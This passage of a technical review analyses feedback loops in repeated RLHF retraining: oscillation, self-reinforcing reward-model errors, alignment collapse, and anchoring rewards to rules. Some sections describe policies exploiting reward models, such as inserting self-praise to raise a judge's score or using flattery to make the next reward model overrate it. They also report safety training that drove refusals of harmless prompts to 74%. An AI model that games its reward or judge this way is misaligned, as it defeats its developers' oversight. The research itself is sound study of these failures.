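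Xu tested the idea on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model produced large changes on several safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also changed the results substantially. However, Xu compared individual trained models and acknowledges that noise in the training algorithm makes results vary between runs, so some of the differences may not be due to the reward.

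Developers can also use this sensitivity deliberately. Xu describes an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, who gave models 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 points for each token by which they missed a requested length. Missing the length by 100 tokens lowered the score by only 0.03 points, but the models learned to write to the requested length. Among equally correct answers, the one closest to that length scored highest.

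### Normalised rewards, fresh outputs and an entropy bonus

Christiano and colleagues anticipated several of these problems in their 2017 system. They normalised the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which was 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games. They used several reward models and normalised each one's scores before averaging them, which also stopped a model with unusually large scores from dominating the average.

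Normalisation removes a shift that affects all scores equally, and it keeps the typical size of the reward constant relative to any penalty or bonus. If the developer subtracts one overall mean, shifts that differ between prompts remain. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) handles these in theory with a calibration policy that sets the offset for each prompt. The choice of calibration policy does not affect which policy is best.

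Rescaling can also change the reward by itself. If the policy's outputs become more alike and the standard deviation of their scores halves, dividing by it makes the gaps between scores twice as large as they would be under a fixed scaling rule. This can happen even if the reward model would have given those outputs the same scores before.

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, because they expected these to cope better with a changing reward. The versions they used learn from the policy's latest behaviour and then discard that data, so they don't keep training on old scores. But these methods also use value estimates, which can become outdated when the reward changes.

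The third precaution was an entropy bonus. The algorithm for the robot tasks limits how far the policy can move in one update and relies on this limit to keep the policy trying different actions. The researchers thought this might not provide enough exploration if the reward was changing, so they added a bonus of 0.01 on every robot task except one, where they used 0.001. They adjusted no other setting of that algorithm.

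Their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, tested parts of the system other than these three measures, such as using several reward models and collecting comparisons throughout training. They therefore do not show how much any of the three measures helped.

### Relabelling stored experience

Discarding old behaviour is wasteful, particularly for robots that need many attempts to learn a movement. Off-policy algorithms save past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it. Each entry records a situation, an action, what happened next and the reward. When the reward model changes, the stored rewards become out of date. If an early reward model scored a clumsy movement 0.8 and the current one scores it 0.1, the algorithm keeps learning from the 0.8.

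In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) solved this by relabelling, which means using the reward model to recalculate all the rewards in the buffer after each update. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 comparisons, with ten runs for each version. Relabelling significantly improved performance, but they published only learning curves, without figures for the gain.

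The complete PEBBLE system also let the robot explore before it received any feedback. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method with up to 2,100 comparisons did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward.

That comparison favoured PEBBLE because only PEBBLE had the early exploration. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) later gave both systems the same early exploration and method of choosing comparisons, and PEBBLE still did better in most environments. Reusing old experience can therefore work well despite a changing reward. However, the two systems used different learning algorithms, so the result does not show how much of PEBBLE's advantage came from relabelling.

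*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a more direct test. The researchers added low-quality experience to the buffer with a reward of zero, then trained a simulated walker. The walker performed worse when they left those rewards at zero than when they updated them with the latest reward model. They suggest that relabelling lets an improving reward model gradually correct the initial error, which otherwise persists.

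The main limitation of relabelling, according to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the computation needed to relabel the whole buffer. Relabelling also does not immediately correct the value estimates that the algorithm learned from the old rewards. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that these estimates can remain inaccurate for the current policy's behaviour if the algorithm samples evenly from a large buffer. It proposes drawing half of each training batch from recent experience.

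Training a language model usually involves much less data to relabel. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that GRPO typically uses each batch of outputs for about four updates before generating new ones. The issue returns if a developer keeps high-scoring answers from earlier rounds for fine-tuning, as Meta did with Llama 2, because a new reward model might not choose the same answers.

### Learning from win probabilities

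Newer systems can avoid raw scores altogether. In the continuous system by Asghari and colleagues, the training signal for an output A, compared with another output B for the same prompt, is

P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

where ε is the small positive constant that prevented the collapse in performance. Any shift in the scores for that prompt cancels out. Wide gaps have a limited effect, because a gap of 5 points gives a signal of 0.493 before adding ε, and a gap of 10 gives just under 0.5.

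The signal also stays small near a tie. A gap of +0.02 gives +0.005 and a gap of −0.02 gives −0.005, again before adding ε. GRPO with a group of two outputs would give advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases, so a change in the gap's sign would have a much larger effect.

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses a similar signal, the probability that an output beats a known correct answer. But it keeps a value model, which creates a new difficulty because the reward depends on the correct answer and the policy has no access to that answer while writing. The value model is therefore inconsistent with the policy if it is given the answer, and with the reward if it is not.

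Asghari and colleagues also changed the KL penalty's reference from a fixed policy to a moving average of the policy's recent weights. This restrains sudden changes but sets no fixed limit on how far the policy can eventually move. A preference that keeps reversing should therefore have little effect, while a small preference that persists could still move the policy a long way. They did not publish ablations of the moving average or the win-probability signal, so the contribution of each is unknown.

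They tested ε, and removing the effect of score shifts was evidently not enough without it. The constant is itself a deliberate upward shift that makes every sampled output look slightly better than the comparison alone would suggest. In their experiments, it let training continue without lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier policy, both of which gave worse results.

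## Oscillation between over-corrections

A reward that changes from round to round can make the policy oscillate, so that successive rounds overshoot in opposite directions instead of settling.

Random variation can look like oscillation. Two training runs on the same data usually give slightly different policies, so any measurement taken over several rounds will go up and down a little, even if no round over-corrects the previous round's error. If three successive values are pure noise, the second is the highest or lowest two times in three. A single rise followed by a fall is therefore weak evidence of oscillation.

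Steady drift is easier to recognise than oscillation because the changes keep going in the same direction, as when a policy's answers grow from 500 words to 700 and then 900.

### An illustration with answer length

An invented example shows how oscillation can arise even when every label is accurate. Suppose the true quality of an answer depends only on its length and peaks at 200 words:

quality = −½ × (length − 200)²

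The reward model can learn only a slope, the change in score per extra word. The developer uses latest-only training, which fits the reward model only to comparisons from the current round. If the policy's mean length is m words, the fitted slope matches the true curve's slope at m, which is 200 − m. The reward model therefore scores longer answers higher when the mean is 100 words (slope +100) and shorter answers higher when it is 225 (slope −25).

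Each round, the policy restarts from a reference policy that writes 100 words, and pays a penalty of (b/2) × (length − 100)² for moving away. This penalty stands in for the KL penalty, which also grows with the square of the shift if lengths follow a bell curve of fixed width. Training to the optimum gives

new length = 100 + (200 − m)/b

The results depend heavily on the penalty strength b:

| Round | Slope, b = 0.8 | New length, b = 0.8 | Slope, b = 2 | New length, b = 2 |
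|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | +100 | 225 | +100 | 150 |
| 2 | −25 | 69 | +50 | 125 |
| 3 | +131 | 264 | +75 | 137.5 |
| 4 | −64 | 20 | +62.5 | 131 |

The best achievable length maximises true quality minus the penalty. With the stronger penalty (b = 2), this is 133 words, and the policy settles there after overshooting a little each round. With the weaker penalty (b = 0.8), it is 156 words, but the policy moves further from it every round. If lengths cannot fall below zero, the policy ends up alternating between 0 and 350 words.

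Labellers prefer shorter answers when answers are longer than 200 words and longer ones when they are shorter than 200, so the labels always favour the right direction. The error arises because the reward model wrongly applies a slope measured at one length to every other length. With b = 2, labellers prefer longer answers in every round, yet the policy's answers still get shorter in rounds 2 and 4, because the slope is weaker in those rounds and the penalty pulls the policy back towards 100 words.

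### When the swings die out

Each round multiplies the distance from the best achievable length by −1/b, so the policy lands on the opposite side of that length. The swings die out only if b is greater than 1, which makes each error smaller than the one before. With b = 2, an error of 20 words becomes an error of 10 words in the other direction, then 5 in the original direction. With b = 0.8, the same error grows to 25 words and then 31. When b is exactly 1, the policy alternates between 100 and 200 words forever.

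A stronger penalty can meet this condition, but it keeps the policy further from the true peak at 200 words. Smaller steps avoid that problem. Suppose the policy continues from its last length and covers only half the distance to the new optimum before the developer retrains the reward model. With b = 0.8, the lengths are then 100, 162.5, 154.7 and 155.7, which is almost exactly right after three rounds. Adding older comparisons also reduces the response to each new error. A reward model that could learn the whole curve would need neither remedy, as long as its comparisons covered a wide enough range of lengths.

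In practice, policies often remain well short of the optimum, so a weak KL penalty alone does not imply oscillation. The risk is greatest when a developer trains the policy for a long time against a reward model fitted to a narrow range of outputs.

### The repeated-retraining theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this condition in *Performative Prediction*, for models whose predictions change the data that the next model learns from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In RLHF, the reward model changes the policy, which produces the outputs for the next comparisons.

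The theorem covers a model that a developer repeatedly retrains to the exact minimum of its loss, each time on the data that the previous model gave rise to. It uses three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how much the data move when the model changes. If the model's parameters change by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which examples must shift to turn one distribution into the other.
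- **Smoothness, β**, limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or the examples change.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, is a minimum amount of upward curvature in the loss. It guarantees a single best model for each dataset and stops that model from moving far after a small change in the data.

Here β and γ are not the KL coefficient and the discount factor that usually have those names in reinforcement learning. Retraining converges if

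ε < γ/β

Each round multiplies the distance from the final model by a factor of at most εβ/γ. A factor of 0.5 leaves about 3% of the original distance after five rounds, while a factor of 0.9 takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of it.

The length example fits the theorem exactly if the reward model learns its slope by minimising half the squared error. Then β and γ are both 1. Raising the reward model's slope by 1 lengthens answers by 1/b words, which lowers the next measured slope by 1/b, so ε is 1/b. The condition becomes 1/b < 1, or b > 1.

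Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In one of their examples, the loss is linear, and the model alternates between 1 and −1 however weakly the data respond to it. In another, the data jump suddenly when the model crosses a threshold, and the model alternates between 1 and 0. If each response has the same sign as the previous error, a factor of 1 or more can make errors grow in a single direction instead of oscillating.

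When retraining converges, the model is the best fit to the data it helped to produce, but it may still be a poor model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data no longer contradict the model even if a better one exists.

### Why the guarantee does not cover neural reward models

Strong convexity fails first, because a neural network's loss has many minima and very different weights can produce the same scores. Even for a reward model with a single parameter, the Bradley-Terry loss can be nearly flat. Its curvature with respect to the score gap is P × (1 − P), where P is the predicted preference probability, so the curvature is 0.25 when two scores are equal but only about 0.007 when they differ by 5 points. For simple models, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the square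 of the parameters, which restores the curvature but does not make a deep network's loss convex.

It is also doubtful that small changes in the reward model have only small effects. When the KL penalty is weak and two answers have nearly equal rewards, a small change can greatly alter the policy's outputs, and therefore the next round's data.

The basic theorem also requires the same model to produce the same data whenever a developer deploys it. This assumption fails when each round of training starts from the policy's previous weights, because the policy's outputs then depend on earlier reward models too. The theorem assumes unlimited data as well. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove a weaker result under a stricter condition, ε < γ/(2β). With enough samples in each round, the model probably ends up close to the stable point, but sampling noise can keep it moving around there,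 which a developer could mistake for oscillation.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions of the theorem to reinforcement learning, systems with memory, and generative models trained on their own outputs. These extensions all still require some limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. A neural reward model may still converge without the guarantee. Because ε is hard to measure for a language model, the theorem is more useful for explaining what makes oscillation likely than as a test developers could run.

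### Cycling in generative adversarial networks

The best-studied oscillations in machine learning come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the problem to two learned numbers, θ and ψ. Every real example is the number 0, the generator outputs the single number θ, and the discriminator learns only a slope ψ, like the reward model in the length example.

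If the generator's output, θ, starts above the correct value of 0, the discriminator learns to favour lower numbers, and the generator moves down. The discriminator's slope, ψ, is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The slope then gradually reverses, and the process repeats on the other side. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with infinitely small training steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so θ and ψ circle the correct solution without getting closer to it. With finite steps, updating both at the same time makes them spiral outwards at any learning rate. Adding noise to the examples or penalising a steep discriminator makes training converge.

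The two-number GAN oscillates for a slightly different reason than the length example. In the length example, the reward model's slope is correct at the start of each round, but the policy follows it too far. In the GAN, the discriminator's slope lags behind the generator's position, even when the steps are tiny. Latest-only training with long rounds is closer to the length example. A reward model that updates continuously but slowly could lag as the GAN's discriminator does.

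Training each network to its optimum can cause cycling too. In an example from *Fictitious GAN* (2018), the generator alternates between always producing 1 and always producing 0. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) constructs a case where the real data are three points on a circle and the generator can produce only one point at a time. The discriminator favours a real point that the generator is not producing, the generator moves there, and the discriminator then favours another.

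RLHF labels depend less on the model being trained than GAN labels do. A GAN's discriminator learns from real images, which don't depend on the generator, and from generated images, which are labelled fake however good they are. Its best judgement of the same image therefore changes as the generator changes. In RLHF, a comparison records which output people prefer, regardless of which policy wrote it. If the labellers' standards stay the same, a preference recorded in round 1 is still correct in round 5, so human labels give the reward model a fixed target outside the loop. They don't prevent overshooting, as the length example shows, but they help move the policy back towards good answers.

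### Oscillation in jointly trained judges

Evidence that language models oscillate in training is weak. The clearest case comes from a system that resembles a GAN more than ordinary RLHF. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a single language model to play two roles, a policy and a critic. The policy answers questions, and the critic compares each answer with an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the wrong answer.

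Cai and colleagues normally drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of the policy's past answers. When they removed this store, the critic's reward oscillated severely after about 300 training steps. The critic eventually defaulted to declaring ties, and the policy stopped improving. The researchers infer that the policy was cycling through patterns that the critic could no longer recognise. If so, forgetting was a cause of the oscillation, but a reward curve cannot show which patterns came back.

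A milder oscillation appeared even with the store in place. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write poetry, the policy's and critic's rewards rose and fell, as did the reward on held-out prompts, despite an overall upward trend. Training was stable on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, but those runs used a smaller model, so the task may not fully explain the difference. Cai and colleagues note that some of the oscillation could reflect real ambiguity between equally good styles of poetry.

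Other researchers take precautions against the same problem. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) calls cycling and discriminator forgetting common failures of adversarial training, and trains its discriminator on recent and older outputs. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps a store of older examples, and updates its discriminator several times for each policy update so that it lags less behind the policy. These precautions show that researchers expect instability, but they do not measure it.

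Training without a store of past answers does not always lead to cycling. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a separate judge to estimate whether an answer came from a reference set or from the policy. They skipped updates when the judge was already too accurate, and used a KL penalty. Only the last of their five experiments added a store of past answers and a slowly moving average of the judge's weights. The multiplication experiment had neither, and its policy still matched one trained with an exact check of correctness. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell which precaution made the difference.

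### Length, refusals and repeated rounds

In published results, answer length mostly appears to drift in one direction. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training raised a model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the length grew throughout the run. *AIPO* (2024) found that repeated rounds of preference training made excessive length worse.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, come closest to testing the length example. Their reward came from a simple discriminator that used eight features, including length, to distinguish expert answers from the policy's. When they fitted the discriminator once and froze it, average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert answers averaged 532. When they refitted it during training, length stayed near 648 tokens and they saw no instability.

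Their method avoids the conditions that cause trouble in the length example. The discriminator used both length and its square, so it could represent a peak. The researchers alternated refitting with policy updates instead of training the policy to its optimum each time, and they gave the initial data half the total weight in each refit. The result shows that refitting can correct a length error without overshooting badly, but the researchers did not test latest-only training.

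Safety training can over-correct. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful political requests. The share of unsafe responses on a wider set of tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%. A developer might respond with training that makes the model too permissive, which would complete the oscillation, but the experiment did not include this step.

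*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes "training oscillation" in repeated rounds of DPO, where each round's policy becomes the reference policy for the next. With 10% of the labels deliberately reversed, the policy's win rate against the starting model was 56.8%, 61.5% and 59.7% after the first, second and third rounds. Several other measures also fell in the third round, so the decline is probably real, but one rise and one fall cannot establish oscillation. With no reversed labels, the win rate rose in every round. The collapse that Asghari and colleagues reported in earlier continuous systems was a one-way failure, so it does not show oscillation either.

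The most direct evidence from repeated RLHF rounds suggests that the process settles. Wolf and colleagues asked whether retraining solves over-optimisation, delays it, or produces a recurring cycle. Over four rounds, over-optimisation tended to decrease, and for most methods the gains in gold score became small after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained, but they did not report a recurring cycle. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, and a fixed gold reward model supplied consistent labels. They also averaged results over several runs, usually eight, which would partly hide any oscillations that occurred at different times in different runs.

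## Errors that retraining reinforces

An error is self-reinforcing when each round's labels correct it too weakly or not at all, so retraining leaves it in place or enlarges it. When training oscillates, by contrast, each round's labels do correct the previous round's error, but the policy then moves too far the other way.

Ordinary over-optimisation can happen against a frozen reward model, and retraining the model on fresh labels for the exploitative outputs should then lower their scores. An error is self-reinforcing only if it persists after such retraining, so a single round can't show whether it is self-reinforcing.

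### How a policy narrows its own data

Suppose that numbered lists make no difference to quality, but the first reward model gives every answer with a list an extra 0.5 points. The reference policy uses lists in half of its answers. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, training to the optimum raises that share to 99.3%. The developer then collects 10,000 comparisons, each between two answers drawn independently from the new policy. Only about 133 of them compare an answer that has a list with one that doesn't, and the rest contain no evidence about whether lists deserve extra points.

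| Extra points for a list | Answers with lists after training | Comparisons in 10,000 that could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 3,932 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 133 |
| 1.0 | 99.995% | 1 |

The next round contains less evidence against an error when the error is larger. A developer who suspected the error could find it in the 133 comparisons, where labellers would choose the list about half the time and the reward model would predict that they choose it 62% of the time. But training minimizes the average loss over all the comparisons, and removing the bonus would lower that average by only about 0.0004. A reward model that is trained from its previous weights may therefore keep the bonus for many rounds.

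Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the same process in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Features that the reward model overrates become steadily more common in the comparisons, features it underrates disappear, and errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives. The loss of an underrated feature may be harder to notice, since a developer who reads the outputs will see an overused feature, such as lists, but may not notice that a style is missing.

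Casper and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. The term comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), where it means a change in the data caused by a learning system's own predictions or behaviour. In one example from the paper, a content recommendation system is rewarded for predicting what its users will click. It can improve by learning its users' tastes, but also by shifting its audience towards people whose clicks are easier to predict.

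Reinforcement learning makes outputs less varied even when the reward model is accurate. Pretraining teaches a language model to match the frequencies in its data, but reinforcement learning rewards it for concentrating on the highest-scoring outputs. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Casper and colleagues point out that it can be useful, because a model that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times and "no" once. It does harm where people want variety, such as a balance of men and women across many outputs. In repeated rounds, it also leaves the next reward model with less to learn, because two nearly identical outputs provide very little information.

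Casper and colleagues class the shift as tractable, meaning that better methods could solve it without abandoning RLHF.

### The policy's effect on the next reward model

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing outputs, and the reward model follows by being retrained on them. A small change to the policy therefore affects its expected score both by changing which outputs the current reward model scores and by changing the data used to train the next one.

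The true gradient, which gives the best direction for adjusting the policy, includes a term for the policy's effect on the next reward model. Standard algorithms such as PPO omit this term because they treat the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors and then produce training data that reinforce them, a failure they call alignment collapse.

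They prove that using the true gradient is equivalent to ordinary training, KL penalty included, with a different reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

- **r(x, y)** is the score that the reward model gives to output y for prompt x, after retraining on the current policy's outputs.
- **I(x, y)** is the output's influence: the change in the reward model's weights if this output counted slightly more in its training data. It equals −H⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on this output and H is the curvature of the whole loss. An output that the reward model misjudges badly tends to move the weights further, while strong curvature holds them in place.
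- **g** is the direction in which a change to the reward model's weights would raise the policy's average score fastest.
- **The angle brackets** denote an inner product. It is positive if the output would push the weights in a direction that raises the policy's average score, and negative if it would lower that score.

The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, because it requires inverting H. Gauthier and colleagues replace it with an approximation that looks only at how training on an output changes that output's own score. When the labels are numerical ratings, the approximation is

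−(r − U) × s

where U is the output's true quality and s measures how easily training moves its score. Suppose answer A scores 8 but has a true quality of 5, while answer B scores 6 and has a true quality of 7. If s is 1 for both, the corrections are −3 and +1. Standard training favours A by 8 to 6, and the corrected reward favours B by 7 to 5.

In this example the corrected reward exactly equals true quality, but a developer who knew the true quality of every output would not need a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a lookahead version, which estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an output's score, this method treats the score as still too high and subtracts more.

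The correction also depends on accurate labels. The added term rewards the policy for outputs that will lead the next reward model to give higher scores. If the labels are accurate, the policy can earn this bonus only with outputs that the reward model underrates. But if labellers overrate flattery, the policy can earn it with flattery, which trains the reward model to overrate flattery too. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that telling people what they want to hear is optimal for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it.

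*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* recommends nearly the opposite approach, which is to keep such incentives hidden so that a learner behaves as if it could not gain by changing its own future data. Standard RLHF already does this to some extent by leaving out the extra term.

### A simulation with a small reward model

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the correction in a simulation where the policy outputs ten numbers instead of text. True quality has a maximum of 10 at one target point and falls off in a bell shape around it. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 training steps, and then the reward model trains on the 50 most recent labelled outputs, five of which are new.

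The policy reached the target with the correction, whereas with standard training it moved towards the target at first and then drifted away. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave similar results. However, this version of the correction used the true quality of each output, which standard training did not, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from anticipating the next reward model.

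In the appendix's experiments with standard training, reward-model buffers of 1, 50 and 500 samples did not reliably prevent the collapse, but keeping the full history, which grows to about 20,000 samples, let the policy approach the target. The buffer of 500 covers only the latest 100 rounds, or 2.5% of the run. Enlarging the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units, with the buffer still at 50, also largely eliminated the collapse.

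Standard training that ignores the policy's effect on the reward model therefore doesn't always lead to collapse. In this simulation, the collapse also required a small reward model and a short memory. The design also causes some of the narrowing, because the random variation in the policy's outputs shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 over the run, making late samples nearly identical.

### Why accurate labels may not remove the error

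Retraining doesn't remove the error even though all the labels in the simulation are accurate. One explanation comes from a simpler case that Gauthier and colleagues analyse mathematically, in which the reward model is a weighted sum of features and the policy always produces the highest-scoring output under the current weights.

Suppose the two features are accuracy and a confident tone. The reward model starts with weights of 3 and 1, although a confident tone adds nothing to true quality. With a penalty of half the squared size of the output, the best output has accuracy 3 and confidence 1, the same ratio as the weights. It scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. If its true quality is 6, the label reveals an error of −4, and retraining with a learning rate of 0.05 changes the weights by

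0.05 × (−4) × (3, 1) = (−0.6, −0.2)

The new weights are 2.4 and 0.8, still in a ratio of 3 to 1. The label correctly indicated that the score was too high, but not which feature was responsible. The policy's next output has the same ratio, so the next update preserves it again. An accurate answer in a modest tone would expose the error, but the policy never produces one. Gauthier and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this process settles at a point that is worse than the best output.

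Any variation between outputs would weaken this result, because the labels could then help separate the two features. The outputs of real policies do vary, but the example with numbered lists shows that little useful variation may remain.

Gauthier and colleagues also offer an explanation based on timing. By the time retraining has corrected one overrated region, the policy has moved to another that the reward model has not yet learned to judge. This could keep quality low for a long time, but the errors are new each time, and retraining does correct them. The explanation fits their description of a persistent exploitation cycle better than their claim that retraining reinforces the errors being exploited.

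Limited capacity is a third reason. A reward model that cannot represent true quality has to give up accuracy on some outputs to gain it on others, as in the length example, where the reward model could learn only a slope. The benefit of the larger network supports this explanation. Language-model reward models have far more capacity, but human preferences are also far more complicated than a bell-shaped peak, so it is unclear whether these models have enough capacity to represent them.

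Like the repeated-retraining theorem, the general theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during the neural-network simulation, and it failed at every one. The approximate correction still pointed in almost the same direction as one calculated with the full curvature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions). That supports the approximation, but the proof does not cover neural reward models.

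### The test on a language model

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as the policy and ran for 500 steps with one prompt per step. At each step the policy wrote eight short answers, the algorithm selected one, and the policy trained to make that answer more likely. The reward model then trained on a comparison between the selected answer and one from a frozen copy of the starting policy. Only the reward model's final layer could change, which keeps its loss convex but limits what it can learn.

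The frozen copy was also the oracle that supplied the labels. It rated an answer by the probability it assigned to the words, so "true quality" here meant resemblance to text that the starting model would generate.

After training, the models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and another language model judged the answers in pairs:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
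|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with oracle labels against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% is weaker evidence for the correction than it appears. With the correction, the oracle judged all eight candidates at each step, while in standard training it labeled only the selected answer, so the corrected policy received much more information from the oracle. The oracle also gives higher scores to text that the starting model assigns high probability, so the correction may have worked partly like a stronger KL penalty.

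The lookahead version is a fairer test because it selects answers without the oracle, although the oracle still labels the reward model's training data. Its estimates had the right sign in 93% of cases, and it changed which answer the algorithm selected in 224 of the 500 steps. But the benefit was small, with 30% of comparisons won, 25% lost and 46% tied. The p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The p-value also accounts only for variation between questions, not between training runs, because each method was trained once.

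The published comparisons are all between trained models, so they don't show whether standard training made the policy worse than it was at the start. This makes them weak evidence that alignment collapse occurred in the language model. In the rounds that Wolf and colleagues simulated, over-optimisation tended to decrease.

### Reward models anchored to a rule

A developer can break the loop by taking some labels from a source that the policy cannot influence. In *Cooper*, Hong and colleagues used a program called Math-Verify to confirm the correct solution in each of the reward model's training pairs. At every step, the policy wrote 16 solutions to a problem, and GRPO updated the policy using the reward model's scores. The reward model then trained on one confirmed solution and an assistant model's incorrect rewrite of it.

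The method relies on the program rarely accepting wrong answers. On a test set, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all the correct answers, often because it could not parse their format. It is therefore a reliable source of correct examples, but it would reject many correct answers if it were used to grade everything the policy writes. It is less reliable for confirming that a rewrite is wrong, since 28% of the answers it rejected on the test set were correct.

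Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems and tested them on five sets of mathematics questions. The averages below come from the published scores on each set:

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
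| *Cooper* | 58.0% | 42.7% |

For Qwen trained with the frozen reward model, the paper reports an average of 38.9%, which doesn't match the average of its five scores, though either figure is a severe decline. After about 120 steps, the frozen model's rewards jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, while accuracy fell. Rewards stayed around 0.5 with *Cooper*.

Retraining clearly prevented the exploitation here, even though none of the wrong examples was one of the policy's own exploits. However, the advantage over using the program alone was only about half a percentage point, so the reward model added little to the rule that anchored it. The approach also needs tasks with checkable answers, which excludes much of what developers use RLHF for.

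A rule-based check can also help when the judge is a general language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent. The policy can learn to raise the judge's score by inserting praise for its own prediction. Part of the reward therefore comes from a rule-based check, which self-praise cannot influence. This is ordinary exploitation of a judge, but it could become self-reinforcing if someone retrained the judge on its own inflated scores.

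### Models that supply their own reward

Self-reinforcement is much easier to see in training without outside labels. In one method, a model answers the same problem many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer will nearly always win the vote and be rewarded, because there is no correct label to check it against.

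*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) examines training that rewards a model for agreeing with itself. This training improves reasoning at first, but eventually the reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, and the model often ends up giving the same answer to every problem. The collapse appears only when training uses many problems. Ding attributes it to the problems sharing the model's parameters, which lets a small push towards one answer spread from problem to problem and grow. In experiments on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In Ding's simulations, models that started out confident in their answers did not collapse.

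In this method, the majority vote changes with the policy, without a developer retraining a separate reward model. This makes the method an extreme case of the feedback loop.

A milder version adds the model's own judgement to an outside reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had an agent rate its progress before each action. A positive rating added 0.1 to its reward and a negative one subtracted 0.1, while completing the task typically earned 1 point. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, an agent can take up to 15 steps, so it could in principle award itself 1.5 points without completing the task.

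The timing of this internal reward strongly affected the results. A 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 49.2% of WebShop tasks when it used its ratings only to guide its actions. Counting the ratings as reward from the start of training cut this to 39.7%. Success rose to 56.3% when the researchers waited 40 steps, phased the internal reward in, and removed it before the end of training. Leaving it in place to the end gave 53.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to 39.7% to training that amplified ratings that were not yet reliable. After the internal reward was removed, the agent received only the reward for completing the task, which came from outside the agent.

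### A setback in a production system

Published accounts of repeated retraining in commercial products are rare. One of the most detailed, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 versions of a model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta collected new conversations, had annotators compare responses, retrained its reward models and trained the next version. It then ran seven-day trials with randomly assigned users to measure how much people used the new version.

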